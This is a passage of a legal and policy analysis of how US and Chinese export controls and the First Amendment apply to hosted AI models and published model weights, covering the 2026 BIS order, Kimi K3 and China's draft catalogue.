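Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic had a "plausible out" in section 734.7, which it describes as an exception for widely disseminated software. But the section applies only if the public can get the item itself. Although Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, no customer had a copy of it.

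The section's reference to subscriptions does not change this. Unlike journal subscribers, who receive the journal itself, Fable 5 subscribers receive only answers to their own questions. Anthropic's claim would have been weaker still for Mythos 5, because the public could not even use it.

Anthropic could have argued that if answering one foreigner's question releases the model to that person, then offering to answer everybody's questions ought to make the model available to the public. This argument shows how strange it is to treat an answer as a release of the model, but offering answers to everybody doesn't satisfy section 734.7, because users cannot share a model they do not have. Anthropic's better defence was that it had not exported the models at all.

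### The same model as a download

If Anthropic had instead posted Fable 5's weights on an open website on 9 June, with no limits on sharing, people in many countries would have had copies by 12 June. The weights would have met the definition of "published", so they would no longer have been subject to the EAR or to section 744.22(b).

The other legal theories would not have helped the government much either. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could control models through 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, once it decides which technical features worry it, but the control list also applies only to items subject to the EAR. The theory that a model's answers are exports fails too, because when someone in Jakarta runs a downloaded model, a computer there produces the answers and nobody in the United States sends them.

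The rules therefore gave the government more power over the version that was easier to fix. Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards within three weeks and could apply the change to every customer at once, which it could not have done for copies that people had already downloaded. The House members touched on this problem when they asked whether open-weight models with the same abilities remained unrestricted.

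BIS could amend section 734.7 to keep powerful weights under export controls after publication, as it did for files used to 3D-print guns. That would give it a legal claim against people who shared the weights, but the weights would still be available.

### A letter sent before posting

The government would have a better chance if it wrote to the developer before the upload. Until then the weights are unpublished, so BIS can require a licence before the developer sends them to a foreign laboratory or lets foreign employees work on them. It is much less clear that BIS could use a letter to stop the developer from publishing them.

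The developer would need a licence for the upload under the narrow reading of section 734.7, but not under the wide one. BIS can use an is-informed letter to add a licence requirement for items subject to the EAR, but not to change the regulation that defines which items those are. Under the wide reading, BIS would therefore have to amend section 734.7 or find separate authority in the statute before it could require a licence.

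A developer could also cite BIS's explanation of its January 2025 rule, which supported the wide reading. BIS would answer that it had made that choice only for the time being, and that a letter about a particular model reflects a new judgement of that model's risks. The two sides would also argue again over whether opening a download page is itself an export, a question no court has settled.

A letter would probably stop a large American company from releasing weights, whether or not the letter was legally sound. Anthropic thought the June order was unjustified but obeyed it the same evening. A company that posted weights in defiance of a letter could face prosecution, and it could not undo the release if it lost in court. Companies usually announce important models in advance and increasingly show them to government testers, so officials would often have time to send a letter before the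 release.

A letter would not stop a developer who posted without warning, or a foreign laboratory outside BIS's jurisdiction. It could also be challenged as unconstitutional if weights are speech. Judges Patel and Fletcher objected to encryption licensing because the standards were vague, officials had no firm deadline, and applicants could not get a prompt court ruling. A private letter forbidding a company to publish a file would have the same faults, and other developers would not know what standard officials had applied.

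### Legion's lawsuit

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that makes software for drafting and managing legal cases, sued over the June order in the federal court in Washington. Anthropic itself did not challenge the order in court. Legion had been building Fable 5 into its products, and its developers in Canada lost access. According to The Next Web (2026), Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement.

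In *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, Legion argues that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export control statute. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion contends that no existing export classification covers access to a hosted model. Legion also argues that Fable 5 is informational material, which the Berman Amendment protects from sanctions. One difficulty with that argument is that Lutnick relied on export control law, not the sanctions statutes to which the amendment applies.

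The court does not appear to have ruled on any of this. The department lifted the order a week after Legion sued, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to cancel. Legion could answer that Lutnick claimed the right to impose new requirements and never conceded that the first ones were unlawful. But Patel dismissed Bernstein's case in 2003 because Bernstein no longer faced a real threat of enforcement, and Legion would have to show that it faces one. If the court dismisses Legion's case for the same reason, no judge will have decided whether the government had the authority to stop two models worldwide.

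### Kimi K3 and the threat of sanctions

The dispute soon shifted from hosted models to open ones. On 16 July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which independent measures placed within one generation of the American frontier. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the company posted the weights on 27 July. The US government therefore had eleven days' notice of the release, but an is-informed letter could not have helped because Moonshot was a Chinese company exporting from China.

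According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), the Trump administration seemed certain by 24 July to put some Chinese technology firms on the Entity List, with the aim of protecting the money invested in America's leading models. Sending a listed company items subject to the EAR generally requires a licence. Beijing was meanwhile considering its own export restrictions, which could also cover open weights.

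An Entity List designation could make it harder for a Chinese laboratory to buy American chips or software. It would not prohibit the laboratory from publishing weights or Americans from downloading them, because downloading a file from China is an import. Published American weights would remain available to the listed company because they are not subject to the EAR. The threat of this penalty could still discourage a company that depends on American suppliers from releasing its next model, even though the company would not need permission to release it.

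Part of the American complaint was that Kimi had been built by distilling American models. That part of the complaint concerns distillation rather than publication, so it would apply equally to a Chinese company that distilled an American model and kept the result private.

### The companies' case against a ban

More than two dozen companies, including Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and IBM, responded with a public letter opposing a ban on open weights. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* reports that OpenAI signed a few days later, and dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* reports that the letter eventually had more than 230 signatories. The companies rejected the charge that Kimi was based on stolen material. They argued that distillation is an ordinary technique that every major laboratory uses, and that the government should deal with unlawful copying through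 narrower legal and commercial measures.

OpenAI's signature is more notable than Nvidia's because OpenAI earns most of its money from hosted models, while Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones.

Critics accused Anthropic of supporting a ban, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied it. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Such tests would still restrict publication if developers could not release models that failed. The disagreement is therefore about where to set the capability threshold and who decides whether a model has crossed it.

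Some opponents of controls thought the June order had already shown the harm restrictions can do. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the eighteen-day shutdown helped Chinese developers of open models and showed foreign customers that Washington could switch off an American service. The second point is more convincing, because a company can avoid that risk by running downloaded weights on its own computers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the government should abandon export controls that don't achieve their purpose, and keep a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread.

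These arguments are strongest for models that already have close equivalents, and weaker for an open model that is the first to reach a dangerous ability. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking skills. A few months might be enough for software companies to repair many of the flaws that a closed model had found, but only if they had access to that model. Hedlin proposes that the United States develop safer open models so that users do not have to depend on Chinese ones.

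### Review before release

President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement for the government and AI companies to work together before frontier models are released. The arrangement reportedly leaves out American open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the arrangement should include them, and that the government must be able to restrict models that fail.

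There is a good case for including open models even if the review stays voluntary. Officials can ask the developer of a hosted model to fix a problem found after release, as they did with Fable 5, but with an open model they can only act usefully before release. An American developer might object that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement, especially now that BIS has used a private letter against a company that had worked closely with the government.

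A ban after a failed review would face the usual objection that only law-abiding Americans would obey it, while others downloaded the model from abroad. Tech Policy Press compares this objection to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. The comparison partly answers the objection for models that only American laboratories can build, because a ban on the first upload would leave no foreign copy to download, but it does little to answer it for a model that a Chinese company has already posted.

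### Where controls could still work

In September, Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. This shifts attention from the weights themselves to what people need to make or use them.

Advanced chips are the most obvious thing to control, because they are physical objects with known buyers and training a frontier model takes many of them. BIS took this approach in its November rule. Chip controls can delay the training of a powerful model and limit how many copies a hostile group can run. They work less well against small models, and they do not stop a laboratory that already has the chips from publishing.

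Congress had also begun to consider new powers over models. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *Bipartisan Bill Seeks 'Kill Switch' for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident* (Yona, 2026) describes it as an amendment to the Homeland Security Act that would cover certain companies with frontier models. The bill is not specifically about weights, but a developer cannot switch off downloaded copies, so a duty to keep a working kill switch could amount to a ban on publishing the weights of any model it covered.

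The Remote Access Security Act would not restrict open weights, because it concerns foreigners who use technology remotely, not people who download it. If it became law without a change to section 734.7, BIS would gain clearer authority over hosted models but no more authority over published ones, which would widen the gap that the June order exposed. As of early December 2026, neither Congress nor BIS appears to have adopted a rule specifically restricting the publication of weights. In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open models would look like and whether anyone could carry it out.

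## China's 2026 draft controls on model weights

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on large AI models, and the proposal is unusually clear about publication. The controls would not apply to weights that are already public. Publishing weights for the first time would count as an export and need a licence, which the government promises to grant automatically.

The proposal is part of Announcement No. 48, which the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued jointly. The announcement contains a draft list of controlled technologies, which has no legal force until the ministries adopt it, and a duty to register certain exports, which took effect on the day of issue (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026).

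### The draft list

Since 2001 China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. The draft would add 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict the other 26. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, covering large models, software agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public had until 15 November to comment, including on the technical thresholds.

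The catalogue is separate from China's controls on dual-use items. The Ministry of Commerce's *Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023), which the draft would amend, lets the ministries act on grounds as broad as national security, the public interest and public morals. It also states that technologies with both civil and military uses are subject to export control. A model that complied with the catalogue could therefore, in principle, still need a dual-use licence.

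### The duty to register

Until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone who wants to export a technology on the draft list must first register on MOFCOM's website. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. It applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. MOFCOM can add other situations by notice.

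Registration differs from a licence application because the announcement requires companies to supply information but does not mention approval. In CCTV News's *Ministry of Commerce Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Catalogue* (2026), the ministry says it wants to know what companies plan to export and to guard against possible risks. It leaves each company to judge whether its technology is on the list.

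The registration form suits a private sale better than an open release. It has fields for the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price, most of which a developer who posts weights online cannot supply. The announcement also doesn't list open-sourcing among the situations that require registration. But an open licence permits people abroad to use the model, so it arguably counts as licensing the technology for use abroad.

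Two leading developers seem to have read it that way. In late October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had then released models openly and licensed them abroad. Its post, *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?*, doesn't name the models. Cailianshe's *DeepSeek and MiniMax Complete Registration to Take AI Models Abroad* (2026) adds that MiniMax's registration covered some recent models and some unreleased ones. If so, the government learned about the unreleased models before the public could download them.

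English-language reports tended to describe this as permission. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) presented the companies as having cleared the controls, although the licensing rules were still a draft. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) points out that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models.

### Three thresholds for a restricted model

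The annex to the announcement sets three thresholds for large models. Rong (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, an article in the magazine Nanfengchuang, reports that a model is restricted if it meets any one of them:

- its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as in the American rule of 2025
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, which for this purpose means weights
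- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world

Yuyuan Tantian gives the same three figures.

The parameter threshold catches models that the compute threshold would miss. Many large models now use only a small share of their weights for each token (piece of text), so training them takes much less computation. By the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, a model that has 2.8 trillion weights, uses 50 billion of them at a time, and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a tenth of the compute threshold. If the model used all its weights for every token, training would take about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The draft restricts both versions because both have more than 2 trillion weights.

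The ranking threshold covers small models that perform unusually well. It comes closer than the other two to measuring what the government presumably cares about, but it is much harder for a company to apply. Neither Rong nor Yuyuan Tantian names the ranking that counts, and different tests put models in different orders. The result also depends on whether each version of a model takes a separate place. If so, three versions from one American company could push a Chinese model out of the top ten even though its capabilities had not changed.

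A model's place in a public ranking, unlike its training compute or size, usually becomes known only after outsiders have tested it. A small model might therefore have no rank when its developer first posts the weights, and the weights would already be public by the time it was ranked. A developer that offers hosted access first and posts the weights a few weeks later would be more likely to need a licence. The threshold would favour developers who post weights immediately, unless the final rules require them to estimate a model's rank in advance.

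### Models trained on sensitive data

Other entries depend on the model's training data. The draft prohibits the export of models that provide services after training on China's "core data", and restricts those trained on "important data". Under Chinese data law, core data concerns matters such as national security and the lifelines of the economy. Important data is a wider category that could endanger national security, the economy or public health if leaked.

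Yuyuan Tantian explains that these rules apply to models of any size. A hospital network's small diagnostic model could therefore be restricted if officials classed the network's patient records as important data, even if the model fell far below the other thresholds. The concern makes sense for weights in particular because models can memorise parts of their training data, and someone who has the weights can try to extract that data without the developer noticing.

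The draft controls would allow companies to export high-performing agents with a licence, but would prohibit them from exporting agents designed specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

### Already public, or about to be

The announcement excludes technology that has already entered the public domain "through open-sourcing, publishing academic papers and other means". Like the Wassenaar definition, this clause does not by itself settle whether first publication is exempt.

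The ministry's answers largely settle that question. They list open-sourcing AI technology, along with joint research abroad and work on international standards, among the exports that will receive "automatic licences and other facilitation measures". A developer would not need an export licence if releasing the weights already put them outside the rules. The draft therefore adopts the narrow reading of the public-availability exemption but makes the licence easy to get.

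The ministry distinguishes these releases from other ways of reaching foreign users by whether restricted technology moves out of China. It applies this test to models on the restricted list as follows.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or online software service | Not a technology export |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Not a technology export |
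| As weights that are already public | Outside the catalogue |
| As weights that the developer posts for the first time | Export with an automatic licence |
| From the developer's own cloud abroad | Export; an automatic licence may be available |
| On a foreign customer's own servers | Export that needs a licence |

China's position on hosted access is the opposite of the one the US Commerce Department took against Anthropic in June. The draft treats lightweight versions less consistently, because putting a model on someone's phone gives them a copy of some weights. The ministry may think such versions are too weak to matter.

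Like American law under the wide reading, the draft makes it easier to release a model publicly than to sell it to one customer. The Chinese government chose this result to encourage open-source development.

### How an automatic licence could be refused

The ministry says automatic licensing will "basically" let companies export as soon as they file. If officials keep that promise, getting a licence will take little longer than filling in a form. But the developer must still apply before publishing, which gives the government an opportunity to stop the release. The American rule of 2000 for encryption code required only a notice, which officials had no power to refuse.

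Officials could use that opportunity without openly abandoning the promise by deciding that a model belongs in a different category. The draft prohibits exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restricts exports of AI-assisted methods for finding software vulnerabilities. The best general-purpose models can already do some of this, so a developer might apply to release a chatbot and have officials classify it as a tool for writing malicious code. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in discussions of the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies will not be able to export prohibited technologies at all, so an automatic licence would presumably be unavailable.

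A dispute over training data could have the same result. If officials decided that a developer had used core data, the model would move from the restricted list to the prohibited one. Outsiders can rarely tell from the weights exactly what data a model was trained on, so the outcome would depend on the developer's records and how officials interpreted them.

The ministries could also narrow the automatic licence later. They describe revising the catalogue as routine and promise to remove technologies as they become outdated, but they could as easily exclude the strongest open models from automatic licensing. Developers would by then be used to applying before each release, so the government would not need to create a new system.

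An informal request might be enough to stop a release in any case. A large Chinese company has many reasons to stay on good terms with the government, and officials would know from its application whom to call and when. Bernstein could ask an American court to strike down a licensing scheme as a prior restraint, but Chinese courts do not overturn regulations for violating free speech.

This does not mean that refusals are likely. The government says it wants to support open-source AI, and Chinese developers use open models to win customers abroad. While that support lasts, an official's promise to approve publication can have the same effect as a right to publish, but developers relying on the promise could be refused if the government changed its mind.

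### Kimi K3 and two possible successors

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how the exclusion for public technology works. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which puts it over the parameter threshold. It probably meets the ranking threshold too, since AKE's *China* (2026), a risk consultancy's briefing, reports that independent evaluators placed it third among all model families on several combined benchmarks. But Moonshot posted the weights in July, almost three months before the announcement, so they are already in the public domain. Anyone may continue to copy them, and Rong expects the new rules to have no real effect on the open version.

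The exclusion covers only what Moonshot has released. The draft also covers training technology, and releasing the weights would not exempt any training methods that Moonshot kept secret. A private version of K3 that Moonshot trained further for one foreign customer would also be controlled, at least if the new weights met one of the thresholds.

Suppose Moonshot trains a successor with 4 trillion parameters. It could let foreigners use the model through its website without a licence, however capable the model was. It would need a licence to post the weights, but the ministry's answers suggest that it would get one automatically. If it kept the weights private and installed the model in a foreign company's data centre, it would have to go through ordinary licensing. According to Rong, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 would already face ordinary licensing for such an installation, because it has more than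 2 trillion parameters and its weights are closed.

The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, below the threshold, but Rong ranks it in the world's top ten. Its full weights are also already public on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, under the MIT licence, which lets people use and share them freely. If DeepSeek had kept a model of that size and rank private until the new catalogue took effect, the company would need a licence to post the weights. If newer models then pushed the model down to eleventh place before DeepSeek applied, the company would not need a licence under the ranking test.

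### From the summer's talks to the October draft

The draft is much milder than the proposals that circulated during the summer. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that officials began closed-door talks in June about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both open and closed. MOFCOM led the talks, which involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.ai). TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) cites a July Financial Times report that the ministry was consulting AI and chip companies. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* added that the restrictions might apply to unreleased models.

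The government had published nothing at that stage. The only detailed proposal came from a roundtable of legal scholars, where Chen Bing suggested dividing models into three tiers. Gradient Flow describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

The October draft keeps the idea of treating technologies differently according to their sensitivity, but it doesn't reserve the most capable models for domestic use. A model ranked first in the world would get the same automatic licence for an open release as one ranked tenth, provided it did not fall under a prohibited entry. The prohibitions cover only particular data and uses.

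Companies seem to have had some influence on this outcome. Liu Hongmei and her colleague Liu Jing told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had revised the technical criteria for some AI entries over several months, and that the published version reflected many concerns companies had raised. Yuyuan Tantian is a state-linked outlet with an interest in showing that the government listened, but the change from the summer's harshest option to an automatic licence is consistent with their account.

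### Rival explanations of Beijing's aim

The ministry presents the revision as routine and says it isn't aimed at any country. It justifies the AI entries mainly on security grounds, warning that terrorists or other hostile groups could use malicious-code technology to attack critical infrastructure. This explains the prohibition on that technology well but the rules for large models less well. The draft regulates hosted access and open release most lightly, even though they are the easiest ways for a hostile group abroad to use a powerful model.

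Rong sees the draft as a way to keep ownership of important technology in China. He connects it to Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed that December to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. The Chinese government blocked the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that it would remain independent. The draft's duty to register a change to foreign control and its stricter rules for private transfers both fit this case closely. Buying Manus would give a foreign company something its competitors lack, which it could not get by downloading Kimi K3 because they can download it too.

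Rong also thinks the controls give China leverage in international negotiations on AI. China could indeed tighten the automatic licence in response to American sanctions, or offer to do so in return for concessions on chips. Outlook India also links the plans to China's technological rivalry with the United States. But according to Yuyuan Tantian, officials started preparing the draft in the first half of the year, so it cannot have begun as a response to the American threats that followed Kimi K3's release in July.

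Yuyuan Tantian contrasts the Chinese approach with American attempts to divide countries into friends and rivals. It argues that China regulates the act of exporting, using measurable criteria, and that open weights let researchers everywhere test models for danger. The contrast is weaker than it suggests, because a recipient's country would still matter for some transfers. The ministry has promised easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

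Rong's explanation, a concern with ownership, best fits the draft's treatment of weights. The draft promises to license the publication of models automatically, which would be unlikely if the government mainly feared what foreigners might do with them. The rules may instead be meant to stop foreign companies from acquiring Chinese technology privately while letting Chinese developers keep their foreign users. A government with that aim would also want advance notice of major releases, in case its priorities changed.

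The comment period ended on 15 November, and the announcement set no date for the final catalogue. Until the ministries adopt it, developers must keep registering exports of the technologies on the draft list. The two lawyers told Yuyuan Tantian that companies now mostly want clearer instructions. The most useful instructions for open developers would explain which ranking counts, how quickly an automatic licence is issued, and whether officials may ever refuse it.

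## Whether model weights are protected speech

American courts have protected source code because programmers write it for other programmers to read. Nobody writes model weights by hand, and even an expert learns almost nothing by looking at them. But researchers publish and study weights, and people use them to produce text and pictures, which are ordinary forms of speech.

A law that requires a licence to post model weights is a prior restraint if weights are speech, but if they are not, the government needs only a rational reason for the law. Mark and Scher noted in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that the Supreme Court had never decided whether software or a language model's output is speech.

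### The case for protection

In joint comments to NTIA, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights group, argued for protecting model weights as speech. It admitted that people cannot understand weights directly, and that this might matter to a court. But it thought weights were arguably more expressive than encryption code, because they reflect the patterns in a vast amount of human writing or imagery. On this view, users "read" weights by running them with suitable software, much as they read microfilm by putting it into a reader.

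Researchers often need a model's weights, not just its answers. With the weights, an auditor can work out which part of a question most influenced the answer. CDT cites a group that tested language models for bias against speakers of African American English. The group could not run all its tests on GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface provided only part of the data it needed.

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, bases his argument about AI outputs on two established rights: Americans' right to receive information, whatever its source, and publishers' right to editorial control. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court majority treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as expressive. Barthold thinks AI companies make similar choices when they select training data and decide what a model should refuse to do. The right to editorial control is more useful to someone who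 wants to publish weights, because the developer's choices shape the file itself, whereas a reader who only wants answers can usually get them from a hosted model.

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, applies the editorial argument directly to weights. He argues that a language model's weights are data representing a collection of speech, and that people chose what went into the collection. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. He concludes that courts should apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict the release of such models. He would let the government regulate the algorithms that run the weights under intermediate scrutiny, because he considers algorithms to be instructions. His argument excludes models of other things, such as protein folding.

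If model weights count as speech, the history of the First Amendment also favours their publisher. *Posner, Blackstone, and Prior Restraints on Speech* (Bhagwat, 2016) finds strong support for the view that licensing was the abuse the First Amendment originally addressed.

### Rozenshtein's case against a general right

About a week after CDT filed its comments, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that CDT had misread the encryption cases. In his view, *Bernstein* established only that something can be speech even though it is code, not that code is speech. A court still has to ask whether people use a particular file mainly to communicate or to make a machine do something.

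He thinks weights clearly fall on the machine's side. He printed a short Python program next to the weights of the toy model it creates. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the program, but the weights are a list of numbers, and a real model has billions of them. Even a skilled engineer has to run the model or analyse it with sophisticated software to learn what it does.

Rozenshtein also disputes the argument from research. He borrows Orin Kerr's example of a new padlock. Letting someone take it apart may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make the padlock speech, because any object can teach people about itself. He also rejects the comparison of weights to scientific data, such as seismograph readings, because people mainly use weights to run a model, not to describe the world.

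He allows two exceptions. A restriction on weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because nobody reads its object code. He thinks this would rarely matter, since most people use hosted or closed models. The First Amendment would also cover releasing weights as a protest against AI regulation, but the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

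Rozenshtein later developed the argument with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They add that weights have no author in the usual sense, because a training process produces the numbers. They also argue that a model's answers are not its developer's message, since ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing. They regard models as tools for expression, which get some protection but less than speech does. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) similarly classes sharing weights as conduct.

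### Where each side is weak

Paradis replies that people cannot read the raw data of a digital photograph or a CD either, and both are plainly protected. The comparison is good but incomplete, because a CD player plays the song a musician recorded, while a model produces sentences that nobody has composed. Paradis accepts that models transform their source material far more than a CD does, but he finds no rule that speech must carry a distinct message. Courts protect instrumental music, for example.

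Judge Newman counted object code as speech in the DVD case, partly because experienced programmers can read it, so Rozenshtein overstates when he writes that courts have avoided treating it as protected. The ruling would help publishers of weights more if researchers learned to read weights too. They have begun to, but even a medium-sized model took leading experts months and a great deal of computing power.

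The padlock example also doesn't quite fit language models, because a model can explain chemistry or Roman history, while a padlock teaches people only about padlocks. Some users have good reasons to avoid hosted models. For example, a dissident who runs a model on her own laptop does not have to trust a company with her questions. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* argues that activists need open models to fight authoritarian rule.

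Paradis's argument is weakest in its last step, from speech to strict scrutiny. Even for pure speech, the level of scrutiny depends on why the government is regulating. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court accepted that music was protected but upheld New York's control of concert volume in Central Park because the city was concerned about noise, not the songs. A government worried about what a model can do to computer networks could make the same argument. Rozenshtein is probably right that there is no general right to distribute weights, but a court could still find that a particular restriction burdens speech.

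### Recent rulings on AI output and code

In 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, considered a lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had used the Character.AI chatbot. She was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. According to *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?*, she relied on Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. Barrett had asked whether a company that leaves decisions about content to an AI tool has made any expressive choice of its own.

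Conway's reasoning helps a government that wants to restrict weights, because the argument that weights are a means of producing speech is weaker if the output is not speech. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) goes further and argues that models have no intentions, so their output is not speech and users have no right to receive it. That seems too broad, because a person who uses a model to draft a pamphlet intends to say something, and Mark and Scher think courts would protect the result as the user's own speech.

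The DVD law survived another challenge in 2024. In *Matthew Green v. DOJ*, a computer science professor and an inventor argued that its main provisions should be struck down entirely because they were too broad and a prior restraint. Judge Pillard rejected both arguments. The two had dropped their claims about their own projects. A developer would therefore do better to challenge a licensing law as it applies to a particular model, with evidence about who wanted the weights and why. The Third Circuit's 2026 ruling on gun files also requires that kind of evidence.

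In July 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" technology, which produces fake nude images of real people. Mike Masnick (2026), on the technology blog Techdirt, condemns such tools but considers the law far too broad. The lawsuit could show how precisely legislators must define a harmful ability before banning tools that have it.

### Vagle's proposal

In October 2026, Vagle suggested that the government could regulate model weights without first settling whether they are protected speech, if it built First Amendment protections into any licensing system from the start.

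Congress has a good practical reason to include the protections. Without them, the whole system might collapse if a court later decided that weights were speech, possibly while officials were trying to stop a dangerous release. With them, the government would lose only some time and discretion if weights turned out not to be speech.

The protections would still have drawbacks. A short deadline might expire before officials had finished testing a model, and a judge might need to see classified evidence about the model's abilities. Fair procedures also do not determine whether the government has a good enough reason to refuse a licence.

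### Two versions of a publication licence

Suppose Congress required developers to get a licence before posting weights above a set capability level. It could write the law broadly or narrowly.

| | Broad law | Narrow law |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Those that can carry out specified cyberattacks in government tests, unless an equally capable model is already open |
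| Reason for refusal | National security or foreign policy interests | Evidence that the release would make these attacks much easier |
| Deadline | None | 30 days, after which the developer may publish |
| Court review | None | The government must go to court within the 30 days and prove its case |

If weights are not speech, both laws would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. The differences matter only if a court decides that the licence burdens speech.

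### The licence as a prior restraint

The broad law would almost certainly fail if a court judged it as a prior restraint, because it has the same faults that led Judges Patel and Fletcher to reject the encryption rules.

The narrow law has the safeguards *Freedman* requires. Mark and Scher think a licensing system could survive with clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a duty on the government to justify each refusal. CDT is more doubtful. It says courts would presume a licence requirement unconstitutional, and it treats the safeguards as a minimum.

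CDT's position is probably closer to the law. The film censors in *Freedman* could permanently ban only films that the First Amendment did not protect, such as obscene ones. If weights are protected, a judge would also want a very strong reason for refusing a licence, perhaps the proof of direct, immediate and irreparable damage that two justices demanded in the Pentagon Papers case.

The government could easily show that the damage would be irreparable, because nobody can recall weights after release. It would have a harder time showing that the damage would be direct, since criminals would first have to download the model and decide to use it. Whether the damage would be immediate depends on whether criminals could attack before software companies repaired the flaws.

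The government would prefer that courts apply a more lenient set of cases, about permits that have nothing to do with content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned permits for large events in parks, the Supreme Court waived the *Freedman* requirements for such permits but still required clear standards and effective court review. Mark and Scher therefore go too far when they write that these permits need no procedural safeguards at all. The broad law would fail even the *Thomas* test.

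### The licence under intermediate scrutiny

If a judge accepted that the government cared only about what a model does, she would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, as Judge Newman did in the DeCSS case. Preventing serious cyberattacks is plainly an important interest. The result would depend on the evidence of harm and on how closely the law fit that harm.

Under *Junger*, the government would need evidence that the law reduced a real harm. It has better evidence than it had in 2024, including that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks. This evidence shows that open models can be dangerous, but not that requiring a licence for the next one would help, because anyone can already download GLM-5.3. Officials would need to show what danger the next model would add.

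The government would also have to address foreign releases. NTIA warned that the risks would persist if other countries capable of building such models did not restrict them too. Open models are about half a year behind the best closed ones in hacking skills, so a licence might delay the danger by only a few months. That delay could still be a material benefit if software companies used it to fix flaws. The government's best evidence would be a record of flaws fixed during an earlier delay.

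A publisher could also quote BIS's January 2025 judgement in favour of open weights, and the government would have to explain what had changed since.

The broad law fits the harm badly because it covers a huge model that is useless for hacking and misses a small one that is good at it. A threshold based on model size has the same problem. NTIA gives the example that people make AI-generated images of child sexual abuse with models well below 10 billion parameters. Intermediate scrutiny doesn't demand a perfect fit, so a compute threshold might survive if developers of harmless models could get a licence quickly, but the broad law doesn't promise that.

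SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of frontier models either to certify that they had reasonably ruled out certain extreme dangers or to take precautions that were probably incompatible with an open release. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein thought the bill would survive intermediate scrutiny unless officials rejected every certificate unread or deliberately set standards that nobody could meet.

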